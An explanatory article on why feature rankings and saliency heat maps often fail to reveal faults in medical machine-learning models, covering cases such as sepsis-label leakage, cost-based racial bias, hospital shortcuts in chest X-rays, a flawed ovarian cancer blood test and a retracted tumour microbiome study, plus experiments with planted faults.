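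A formal definition of sepsis does not fully solve this. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many developers use as a label. A model that predicts this onset four hours ahead could therefore seem to give early warning but still flag the patient three hours after these clinicians would have started treatment. However, the clinicians knew the patients were possible candidates for treatment, and might have been slower to suspect sepsis on a ward.

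More recent evaluations also found weak performance, but they do not separate the effect of leakage from other causes. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports that Epic's model for children identified 36% of 189 sepsis cases at eight emergency departments in New York. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that a model used at another hospital system performed worse than its vendor had reported once the researchers accounted for when alerts appeared. Yet children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner after the hospitals introduced it. Other changes in care might explain this, but an inaccurate model can still speed up treatment if its alerts make staff stop and discuss a patient.

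Timing errors have also affected models that recommend sepsis treatment, a type that includes the AI Clinician. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) describes a common way of preparing data that shifts events slightly out of order, so a model sometimes uses a later event to predict an earlier one. The researchers found this mistake in most of the studies they examined from the past decade, including their own. If the test data contain the same shift, the model looks more accurate than it is. In simulations, the affected models recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states.

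A feature ranking would be a poor way to find out that a model mistakenly uses readings taken after treatment. "Blood pressure" looks like a sensible entry whether it was measured before or after treatment, and most rankings give a feature's name and value but not when it was measured.

### Sensible features for the wrong target

A model can also use reasonable features to predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined commercial software that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the software gave Black patients lower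 scores even though race was not one of its features.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias when they compared patients with the same score and saw that the Black patients were considerably sicker. They estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs reasonably well for both groups, so checking its cost predictions would not have revealed the problem.

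A feature ranking would probably have looked reasonable, because past costs, diagnoses and medications are sensible inputs for a model that predicts future spending, and sick people usually have more of each. A ranking shows how the features affect the output, but a clinician would also have to check whether the output measured what the programme needed.

A low rank for race does not make such a model fair. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending a year in group A but $1,500 in group B, because group B has trouble getting care. The groups are the same size, patients in both average four chronic illnesses, and each patient's spending is the same every year. The table compares three models' predictions of next year's cost for a patient with four illnesses.

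| Features in the model | Prediction in group A | Prediction in group B | SHAP value of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of illnesses | $7,000 | $7,000 | Not in the model |
| Past spending | $8,000 | $6,000 | Not in the model |
| Number of illnesses and group | $8,000 | $6,000 | +$1,000 in A, −$1,000 in B |

Neither of the first two models uses group membership. The first gives equally sick patients the same score, but the second gives patients in group B lower scores than equally sick patients in group A. If the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, then under the second model it admits a patient in group A with four illnesses, but a patient in group B needs six.

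The third model makes the same predictions as the second, but its ranking shows the influence of group membership. An auditor who looked only at the rankings would object to the third model and might approve the second. Deleting the group feature from the third model and retraining it would produce the first model, which treats need equally in this example. Deleting the feature would not help if the model could also use past spending.

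A high rank for race does not prove discrimination, since a model may use race to correct for a device whose errors differ by race. A fairness check needs an independent measure of health in each group, such as the chronic illnesses that Obermeyer and colleagues used. TechTarget reports a similar check on Epic's model for children, in which the model detected only 22% of sepsis cases among Black children, 14 percentage points below the overall figure. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because there were only 189 cases in total, but the gap is a reason to investigate. A feature ranking that listed vital signs would not have revealed it.

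Recorded diagnoses, like costs, can understate need when used as a label. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, a review of research on bias in medical data, cites lower rates of cervical cancer screening among lesbian and gay patients than among bisexual patients. With fewer tests, doctors find fewer cancers early. A model trained on recorded diagnoses could then assign too low a risk to patients who are screened less and recommend even less screening for them.

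### Knowing which entry is wrong

The asthma rule was unusually easy to question because it contradicted what even people without medical training would expect, and the researchers could ask doctors who knew how hospitals treated asthmatic patients. An antibiotic order in a sepsis model, or past spending in a model of future costs, doesn't contradict such expectations. Researchers found the faults in those models using information from outside the ranking, namely the times of the antibiotic orders and the patients' chronic illnesses.

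People can miss misleading features even in a readable model. When Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data, they saw that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, like asthma, appeared to lower the risk of death. The original project had missed both problems, although it had caught the asthma rule and chosen a readable model for use with patients. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with these conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they could not confirm this from the graphs and called for further investigation before anyone changed the model.

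## Misleading top features in models built on images and laboratory data

Doctors knew enough to question the asthma rule, but few know how bright the corner of an X-ray should be, or how much of a protein with a certain mass a blood sample should contain. When such features rank highly, clinicians have little knowledge to check the ranking against.

Such features also depend on how staff collected and processed the data. Two hospitals may use different scanners, and a laboratory may analyse its samples over several weeks. A batch effect is a difference in measurements that comes from the equipment, site, date or processing. It does limited harm if every batch has the same mix of sick and healthy patients. But if most of the sick patients are in one batch, a model can learn to recognise the batch instead of the disease.

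### Chest X-rays that identify the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested these models on new X-rays from both places and from a hospital network in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The Mount Sinai rate was higher partly because most of its X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software for Mount Sinai also raised the rate by counting pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

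A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two places combined. Yet its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure is higher because knowing the hospital already goes a long way towards the answer. About 91.5% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 79.9% of the others came from NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every NIH patient a low one. Counting ties as half right, its AUC is the average of those two shares:

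$$\text{AUC from the hospital alone}=\frac{0.915+0.799}{2}\approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images.

The network's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, so the combined figure was a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The drop does not show that training on two hospitals was a mistake, because networks trained on one hospital's images did no better in Indiana, with AUCs of 0.725 (NIH) and 0.756 (Mount Sinai). The Indiana figures are also imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia.

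The researchers also assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, to isolate the effect of the hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
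| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network performed best in internal tests when the hospital was most informative about the diagnosis, but its results in Indiana were then furthest below its internal results. When the hospitals had equal rates of the diagnosis, the internal and external results were almost the same. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, and the researchers obtained it without a heat map.

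They made heat maps for a separate network that they had trained to name the hospital, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. These maps show how a network could recognise the hospital, but not what the pneumonia network used.

Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions per image, on average. Many of those regions must contain parts of the body, so a heat map could highlight the lungs, and probably reassure a radiologist, even if the network was responding to the scanner or the image compression.

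The risk remains even when a model is trained for a single hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient X-rays without error in 6,254 test images. The researchers inspected the images and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a pneumonia model could improve its predictions by detecting which scanner was used.

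### COVID-19 detectors and text markers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. A model could then predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the collections. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They also trained a detector on two collections from the same region of Spain, expecting fewer differences between them.

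DeGrave and colleagues report that both detectors were nearly perfect on new images from their own collections but much worse on each other's. One detector's AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 and the other's from 0.992 to 0.76. Simpler networks had the same problem. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so mismatched labels were not the main reason for it.

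The researchers then used heat maps to look for the shortcuts. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Others highlighted the image's corners, the diaphragm, the left and right markers, or arrows drawn on the image. Because the maps varied from patient to patient, a doctor who saw just one or two could have concluded that the detector was using signs of the disease.

The team edited the images to check what the maps suggested. In one test, they swapped the text markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The detector's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% for the negative image, but fell only from 99.995% to 98.8% for the positive image. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so the marker clearly mattered, but the detector must also have relied on other features to classify the positive image.

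The position of the shoulders was a less obvious clue. They tended to appear at the top edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones, and the heat maps often highlighted them. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, the predicted probability rose from about 0.001% to 0.8%. The prediction was still negative, but the increase supports the idea that the detector used the patient's position.

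The way developers had combined the collections had already raised suspicion, and the drop in AUC strengthened it, but neither showed which details of the image were responsible. The heat maps suggested candidates, which researchers then tested by editing the images. A clinician at the bedside has only the map, and in the respiratory failure experiment, heat maps did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased model.

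DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should require explanations before clinical use, partly because testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that exists there too. In both collections, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the chest. If either is related to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a detector can use it and still pass the external test. They also conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the external performance depended on shortcuts.

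Heat maps show where in an image a network's evidence lies, so they are little help when that evidence is a property of the whole image, such as slight blur. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a study of whole-image differences in COVID-19 image collections, reports that sharpness and contrast alone could separate positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, a widely available collection put together by computer scientists. The researchers found no such shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals.

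Better data collection can prevent many of these faults. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. A model can then infer less about the diagnosis from the hospital, although departments within a hospital can still differ, as in the Mount Sinai data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that adding more data does not necessarily help, and offers software that checks X-ray collections for such problems before anyone trains a model.

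### Surgical ink beside a mole

Before removing a mole, doctors often mark the skin with a violet surgical pen. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether this ink affected a neural network that detects melanoma and was already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images of 130 lesions, of which 107 were harmless moles and 23 were melanomas.

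The ink raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly reduced its specificity, the share of harmless moles that it correctly identified as harmless. Unlike in the X-ray studies, the researchers didn't need a second hospital to find the fault, because they could compare results with and without ink. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) recommends keeping such markings out of training images.

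Winkler and colleagues designed their study to test the effect of ink, so the heat maps linking the blue markings to the false alarms supported an explanation they already had in mind. The maps could not show why the network reacted to ink. It may have learned that doctors mark the moles they find suspicious, or it may have responded to the ink as it would to the blue areas that some melanomas contain. Removing inked images from the training data would address only the first cause.

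A classifier can use ink as a shortcut only if ink appears more often beside one diagnosis than the other. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network for telling early melanomas from invasive ones. The researchers kept inked images in the data, reasoning that ink was probably less of a problem because every lesion in the study needed surgery. This is sensible, but surgeons might still mark the two kinds of melanoma differently. The researchers could have checked by counting the markings in each group.

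### A blood test for ovarian cancer

In 2002, Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a blood test could detect ovarian cancer with near-perfect sensitivity and specificity. The test used mass spectrometry, in which a laser releases molecules from a blood sample on a chip and a machine measures them by their mass-to-charge ratio, or m/z. Each sample produces an intensity for each of many m/z values, and software selects the few values that best separate women with cancer from healthy women. Those values play the same role as the top features in a ranking, but an oncologist cannot interpret a name such as "m/z 2.79".

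The team, from a joint programme of the US National Cancer Institute and the FDA, published its data and the data from two later experiments. The second data set came from the same blood samples run on a different type of chip, and the third came from new samples. Two outside groups independently found signs of bias. In *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) explain that two m/z values, 2.79 and 245.2, were enough to separate every cancer sample from every control in the third data set.

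A value of 2.79 is very strange in mass spectrometry. Even the lightest amino acid has a mass of about 75, and the team had not calibrated the machine for such low values. Readings that low can come from stray particles unrelated to the blood. If they differ between cancer samples and controls, it is most likely because the laboratory handled the two groups differently.

Petricoin's team disagreed, replying that researchers still knew little about very small molecules in blood, and that technicians had placed cancer and control samples on the chips at random, which would rule out a machine effect. But by December 2004, the team stated on its website that the samples in the third data set "were *not* randomized". Baggerly and colleagues had also found that some samples in the original 2002 data were not in random order, although the team had reported in *The Lancet* that they were.

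The order in which a laboratory runs samples matters because measuring instruments drift. Suppose it runs 100 control samples and then 100 cancer samples, all with identical blood, and the reading rises by 0.01 with each run. The controls get readings from 0.01 to 1.00 and the cancers from 1.01 to 2.00, so a cut-off between 1.00 and 1.01 classifies every sample correctly. The drift is the signal the classifier uses, rather than a suppressor variable. If the laboratory alternates the samples instead, the average difference between the groups is only 0.01 and any cut-off is almost useless.

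Holding back some samples as a test set would not expose this fault, because the test samples come from the same runs. Drift can also affect the whole spectrum, so many features will appear to detect cancer. Both problems seem to have affected the ovarian data. Another group chose 18 m/z values that separated cancers from controls in the second data set and found that they also worked perfectly in the third. This was weak confirmation, because Baggerly and colleagues got near-perfect results in the third data set with 18 values chosen at random.

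Baggerly and colleagues also checked whether high readings at the 18 m/z values indicated the same diagnosis in both data sets. For 13 of them, the direction reversed, so a high reading that indicated cancer in one data set indicated health in the other. They argue that this rules out a biological explanation. Poor calibration may have contributed to the reversals. Near the largest peak, the published m/z values were wrong by about 3.9% in the second data set and 2.5% in the third, so the same number could refer to different molecules. That would still undermine the apparent confirmation, because the 18 values would not refer to the same proteins in both data sets.

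Later data from a more precise machine had a similar weakness. The laboratory had run all of the controls before all of the cancers, and the machine broke down during the experiment, mainly affecting the later samples. One peak was high in the healthy women and in only the first half of the cancer patients. A disease would not normally divide patients by the order in which their samples were run. The team replied that it had planned this order and had never claimed to have randomized the samples in that experiment. This answers a charge of dishonesty, but it does not remove the effect of the order on the results.

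Baggerly and colleagues conclude that these data could not show that blood proteins reveal ovarian cancer, and that better experimental design would avoid the problem. They do not rule out that blood proteins could reveal it. The top features helped them find the fault, but only because they knew what the machine could reliably measure and had access to the original readings. The ranking would have looked much less suspicious if the two best values had fallen in the middle of the machine's range, even if the samples had been run in the same order.

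### Microbes that were not in the tumours

In a later cancer study, the top features also looked odd to specialists. In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported that 32 of 33 cancer types had a distinctive mix of microbes. They had analysed 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic data from tumours, normal tissue and blood. Most of their classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate. Several relied on microbes that nobody had reported in humans, including species from the ocean and extreme environments.

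Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) examined the classifiers more closely because of these unlikely organisms. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, they report two major errors, either of which they consider enough to invalidate the study.

The original team had counted human DNA as bacterial DNA. They began with DNA fragments that an earlier step had failed to match to the human genome, but that step had missed over a million human fragments in the average sample. Software then compared the fragments with a database of microbes. The database included no human genome, and thousands of its unfinished bacterial genomes contained stretches of human DNA labeled as bacterial, so the software matched human fragments to bacteria.

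The published data gave an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per bladder cancer sample, but Gihawi and colleagues found 36. When they traced the supposed *Streptococcus* fragments in one tumour, 98.1% matched human DNA. Some of the same critics later analysed 5,734 samples in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* and again found that the original counts were often more than 1,000 times too high.

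The other error affected microbes that were hardly present even in the inflated counts. When Poore and colleagues normalized the counts to remove differences between laboratories and sequencing methods, they accidentally gave different cancer types different values. For a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, the highest-ranked feature in one set of classifiers was a virus called *Hepandensovirus*. The raw data contained no trace of this virus in 17,624 of the 17,625 samples. After normalization, 71 of the 79 adrenal cancer samples had the same value, 3.078874655, although none of those 71 patients had the virus. Only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A rule that flagged all of these samples would find 90% of the adrenal cancers, and nearly half of the samples it flagged would be adrenal cancers.

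A simplified example shows how a zero can come to carry a diagnosis. A common way to normalize a count is

$$\text{normalized value}=\log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{count}+0.5}{\text{total}+1}\times 10^6\right)$$

where the total is the number of fragments from all microbes in the sample. Analysts add 0.5 because zero has no logarithm. A count of zero becomes about −1 if the total is one million and about −3 if it is four million. Suppose one laboratory handles all of the kidney tumours and reads four million fragments per sample, while other laboratories read one million. Every absent virus then has a value of −3 in kidney tumours and −1 in other cancers.

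A further correction for differences between laboratories might not help. Analysts usually set the software to preserve differences between diseases, which they want to study. But if only one laboratory handled kidney tumours, the software cannot separate laboratory differences from disease differences, and may preserve both. Gihawi and colleagues could not establish exactly where the original normalization went wrong, but they suspect a step of this kind that gave the software information about the diagnosis.

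To test the consequences directly, they selected 66 microbes and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero, replaced the zeros with the published normalized values, and ran the original team's code. No classifier could learn anything from the zeros, yet with the normalized values, the classifiers for 32 cancer types had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%, and 14 of them matched or beat the original classifiers' AUC. This is the most convincing evidence in the dispute because it does not depend on how many microbes tumours contain.

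Austin and Korem defended such transformations, arguing that normalization can reasonably link rare microbes to a disease even if their counts are mostly zero. In the example above, if kidney tumours truly contained more microbes than other cancers, the total would be informative, and so would the normalized zeros. Even then, the top-ranked feature would be a virus that was absent, not the total that distinguished the tumours. Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, objects that they misstated his group's argument, which was based on two errors the group had reported and not simply on rare microbes becoming informative.

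Poore's team also defended its findings. *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* cites support from an independent group of patients and from other laboratories. According to *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome*, the team refined its methods in a later study of fungi and argued that it had dealt with the criticisms. Many of the top features in the 2020 classifiers had almost no data behind them, so they would remain unsupported even if better methods found microbes in tumours, which may well contain some.

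The original paper was retracted in 2024, according to *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review. A paper that built on the same work to predict patients' survival and response to drugs was retracted in 2025. More than a dozen studies had used the data by the time Gihawi and colleagues published their criticism. One of these studies included *Methanothermus*, a microbe that lives in hot vents on the sea floor, in a model of breast cancer survival.

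Reading the model's top features did eventually reveal the fault in this case, because the names were odd. But it took specialists who knew where these organisms live and could go back to the raw counts. An oncologist might reasonably have taken an unfamiliar microbe on the same list for a discovery. The normalization error would also have been harder to notice if it had put common gut bacteria at the top.

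## Tests of whether rankings expose faults planted in a model

The asthma rule and the side markers on chest X-rays are well known because somebody found them. Researchers rarely write case reports about faults that a ranking failed to reveal, so measuring how often rankings reveal faults requires experiments with planted faults.

A ranking prevents harm only if it shows the fault, the reader notices it, and the reader then rejects or repairs the model. The chance of all this happening is

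$$P(\text{shown})\times P(\text{noticed, if shown})\times P(\text{acted on, if noticed})$$

If a ranking shows 80% of faults, and readers notice half of those and act on half of what they notice, they stop only 20% of the faults. Software can measure how often a fault appears in an explanation, but measuring how often readers notice it and act on it requires experiments with people. The people in the experiments below judged models of dog breeds, incomes or criminal records, so the results apply to clinicians only indirectly.

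### Heat maps that ignore the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether a heat map depends on the model at all, which is a more basic question than whether it exposes faults. They replaced the learned weights in trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heat map should look very different from the original.

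Some maps changed when the researchers randomized the network's layers, including the plain gradient, which marks the pixels where a small change would alter the output most, and Grad-CAM, a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. But two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same map however many layers were randomized. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A radiologist could therefore see a crisp outline of a tumour on such a map even if the network had learned nothing about tumours.

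After the researchers randomized several of the model's layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but it no longer reliably showed which pixels counted for the prediction and which counted against it. A numerical comparison detected the damage, but a person could easily have missed it.

The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of their training labels but were no more accurate than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognize digits.

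*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later challenged part of this result, reporting that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. The method may therefore be more sensitive to the model than it first appeared.

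Researchers still use the 2018 test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes it among the field's evaluation methods, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of network. The 2025 paper found little similarity between maps before and after randomizing the model's weights, and took this as a sign that its maps show what the model really sees. The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. They may still describe the model wrongly.

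### Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several faults in models and tested both the heat maps and the people reading them. For one fault, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network sorted empty backgrounds into the two classes with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

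The researchers explained the model's predictions with 15 methods, including LIME and SHAP, and compared each heat map with an ideal one that marked only the background. Their similarity score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. This standard is strict because a map that marks only a few patches of sky scores badly, even though it marks the right thing. On a looser standard, which compared each heat map with the same method's map of the empty background, all 15 methods scored at least 0.78. Most of the methods evidently did reveal the model's reliance on the background.

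The maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared the maps for a mislabelled image with those from a network trained with the correct label. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.99, so a developer could hardly use the maps to find labelling errors. This matters in medicine because software often extracts diagnoses from written reports and gets some wrong.

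In the human experiment, 54 volunteers from a university mailing list played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% had some machine learning experience. They saw photographs, the predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated whether they would recommend each model from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One model was sound, and another had learned to associate each breed with a background, such as beagles with canyons. The others had a randomized final layer, had been trained on random labels, or were tested on breeds absent from their training data.

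The volunteers firmly rejected the last three models, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely cited the heat maps. They were less sure about the model that used backgrounds, which got median ratings of 2 with gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image) and 3 with integrated gradients. Most said that its heat maps did not highlight what they expected, but some of these volunteers still recommended it.

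The type of heat map made a large difference. With gradient maps, the average rating was 3.88 for the sound model and 2.35 for the faulty one, which used backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the sound model got 2.81 and the faulty one 3.05, so those maps did not help people tell the models apart.

The experiment had no group without heat maps, so it did not measure how much the maps helped. Dog breeds are also easy to check by eye. A doctor who sees a sepsis risk of 40% has no comparable way to tell that the number is wrong, and might rely more on the explanation.

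### Shortcuts that the user does not know about

In the bird and dog tests, the researchers knew that the background was the fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case where the user doesn't know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to judge bone age from X-rays of children's hands, to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and to recognize dog breeds. In some training sets, they pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto every image in one class, such as hands before puberty. In others, they used vertical stripes or a blurred background.

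They confirmed the fault without any explanation method, by adding the tag to images that the network had put in other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the tagged class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% of the predictions switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every class and every planted signal.

They then compared the heat maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marked only the tag. If a method is useful, its heat maps should match the ideal map closely for a network that relies on the tag and poorly for one that ignores it.

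| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Knee X-rays, network uses tag | Knee X-rays, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The maps marked the tag when the network used it, but they also marked it considerably when the network did not. With SmoothGrad on knee X-rays, the two scores were nearly identical. With gradient maps on dog photographs, the sound network scored higher (0.76) than the faulty one (0.71). This is probably because a tag has sharp edges, which some of these methods highlight whether or not the network uses them. An auditor who saw a bright tag on such a map would have good reason to investigate, but not to conclude that the network relied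 on it.

The blurred background was much harder to find. On hand X-rays, the maps of networks that relied on it scored only 0.13 to 0.21, even though the researchers knew where the blur was. Sharpness was also one of the shortcuts in the COVID-19 collections, so this is a realistic weakness.

A heat map also cannot mark a tag that is not in the image. If 2% of a hospital's X-rays carry the tag and a reviewer checks the heat maps for 20 X-rays chosen at random, the chance that none of those X-rays has the tag is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

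Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on images without the tag, to see whether anything else might alert the reviewer. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. They conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. The low scores support this only weakly, because they mean the maps did differ. A better argument is that a reviewer normally has only one network and nothing to compare its maps with.

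*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. In a test with another planted shortcut, *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) found a modified version of integrated gradients more promising than the alternatives. But people may not notice a difference between two sets of maps that software can measure.

The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale, and the researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The experiment tested SmoothGrad and two other kinds of explanation. One measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, such as a tag. The other lists the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

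| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that only people who were warned and saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model. This is correct if rejection means a median rating below 3. But people who saw heat maps also rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, with or without a warning. Those who saw concept scores after a warning were more sceptical of the sound model too, so the gap between their ratings of the two models was no larger than for people who saw heat maps. The heat maps seem to have raised some doubt, though a median of 3 is not low enough to keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

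### Data scientists who trusted the display

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied ranked features instead of heat maps. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from census records whether someone had earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Five explored it with SHAP. The other six used a display for a readable model like the one Caruana and colleagues had built for pneumonia. (Caruana is also a co-author of this study.)

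The researchers had tampered with the data by changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 data scientists questioned the jump. Three noticed that the data recorded education twice, which can split the credit between two features, as with the duplicate CRP tests. Three objected to arbitrary categories for working hours, and one saw that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing.

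That makes 11 detections out of a possible 44, or one in four. The study's average of 2.5 out of six issues is higher because it includes two issues that people could recognize largely without the display. For one of these, 10 of the 11 participants doubted that a model from 1994 would still work today. Scoring was also generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as a detection.

Yet the data scientists rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7. One looked at the jump at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Others trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available.

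Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw displays whose feature names had been rearranged to put the least important features at the top. They were less confident than the other participants that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model highly for deployment. One who had seen a rearranged SHAP ranking wrote a plausible story about how education, marriage and race lead to a high income.

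The participants faced no consequences for approving this model, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Clinicians also know more about patients than data scientists know about census records, and might notice an implausible entry more often. But explanations did not clearly help the clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment when they used the biased model.

### Different rankings for the same prediction

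A reader who distrusts one ranking might compare it with another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed.

This can happen without any error. Suppose a simple model calculates a risk score as 4 times the lactate, plus half the heart rate, plus 2 times the temperature. The average patient has a lactate of 2.0 mmol/L, a heart rate of 80 and a temperature of 37.0 °C, and the patient being assessed has 2.5, 120 and 37.5. The gradient is the effect of raising a feature by one unit. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the patient's value, and SHAP compares the patient with the average.

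| Feature | Gradient | Gradient × value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | **4** | 10 | 2 |
| Heart rate | 0.5 | 60 | **20** |
| Temperature | 2 | **75** | 1 |

Each method ranks a different feature first. If the features were centred on the average patient and put on a common scale, the last two columns would agree, but the gradient could still give a different order.

Krishna and colleagues measure such differences with

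$$\text{rank agreement}=\frac{\text{number of features in the same position in both lists}}{\text{length of the lists}}$$

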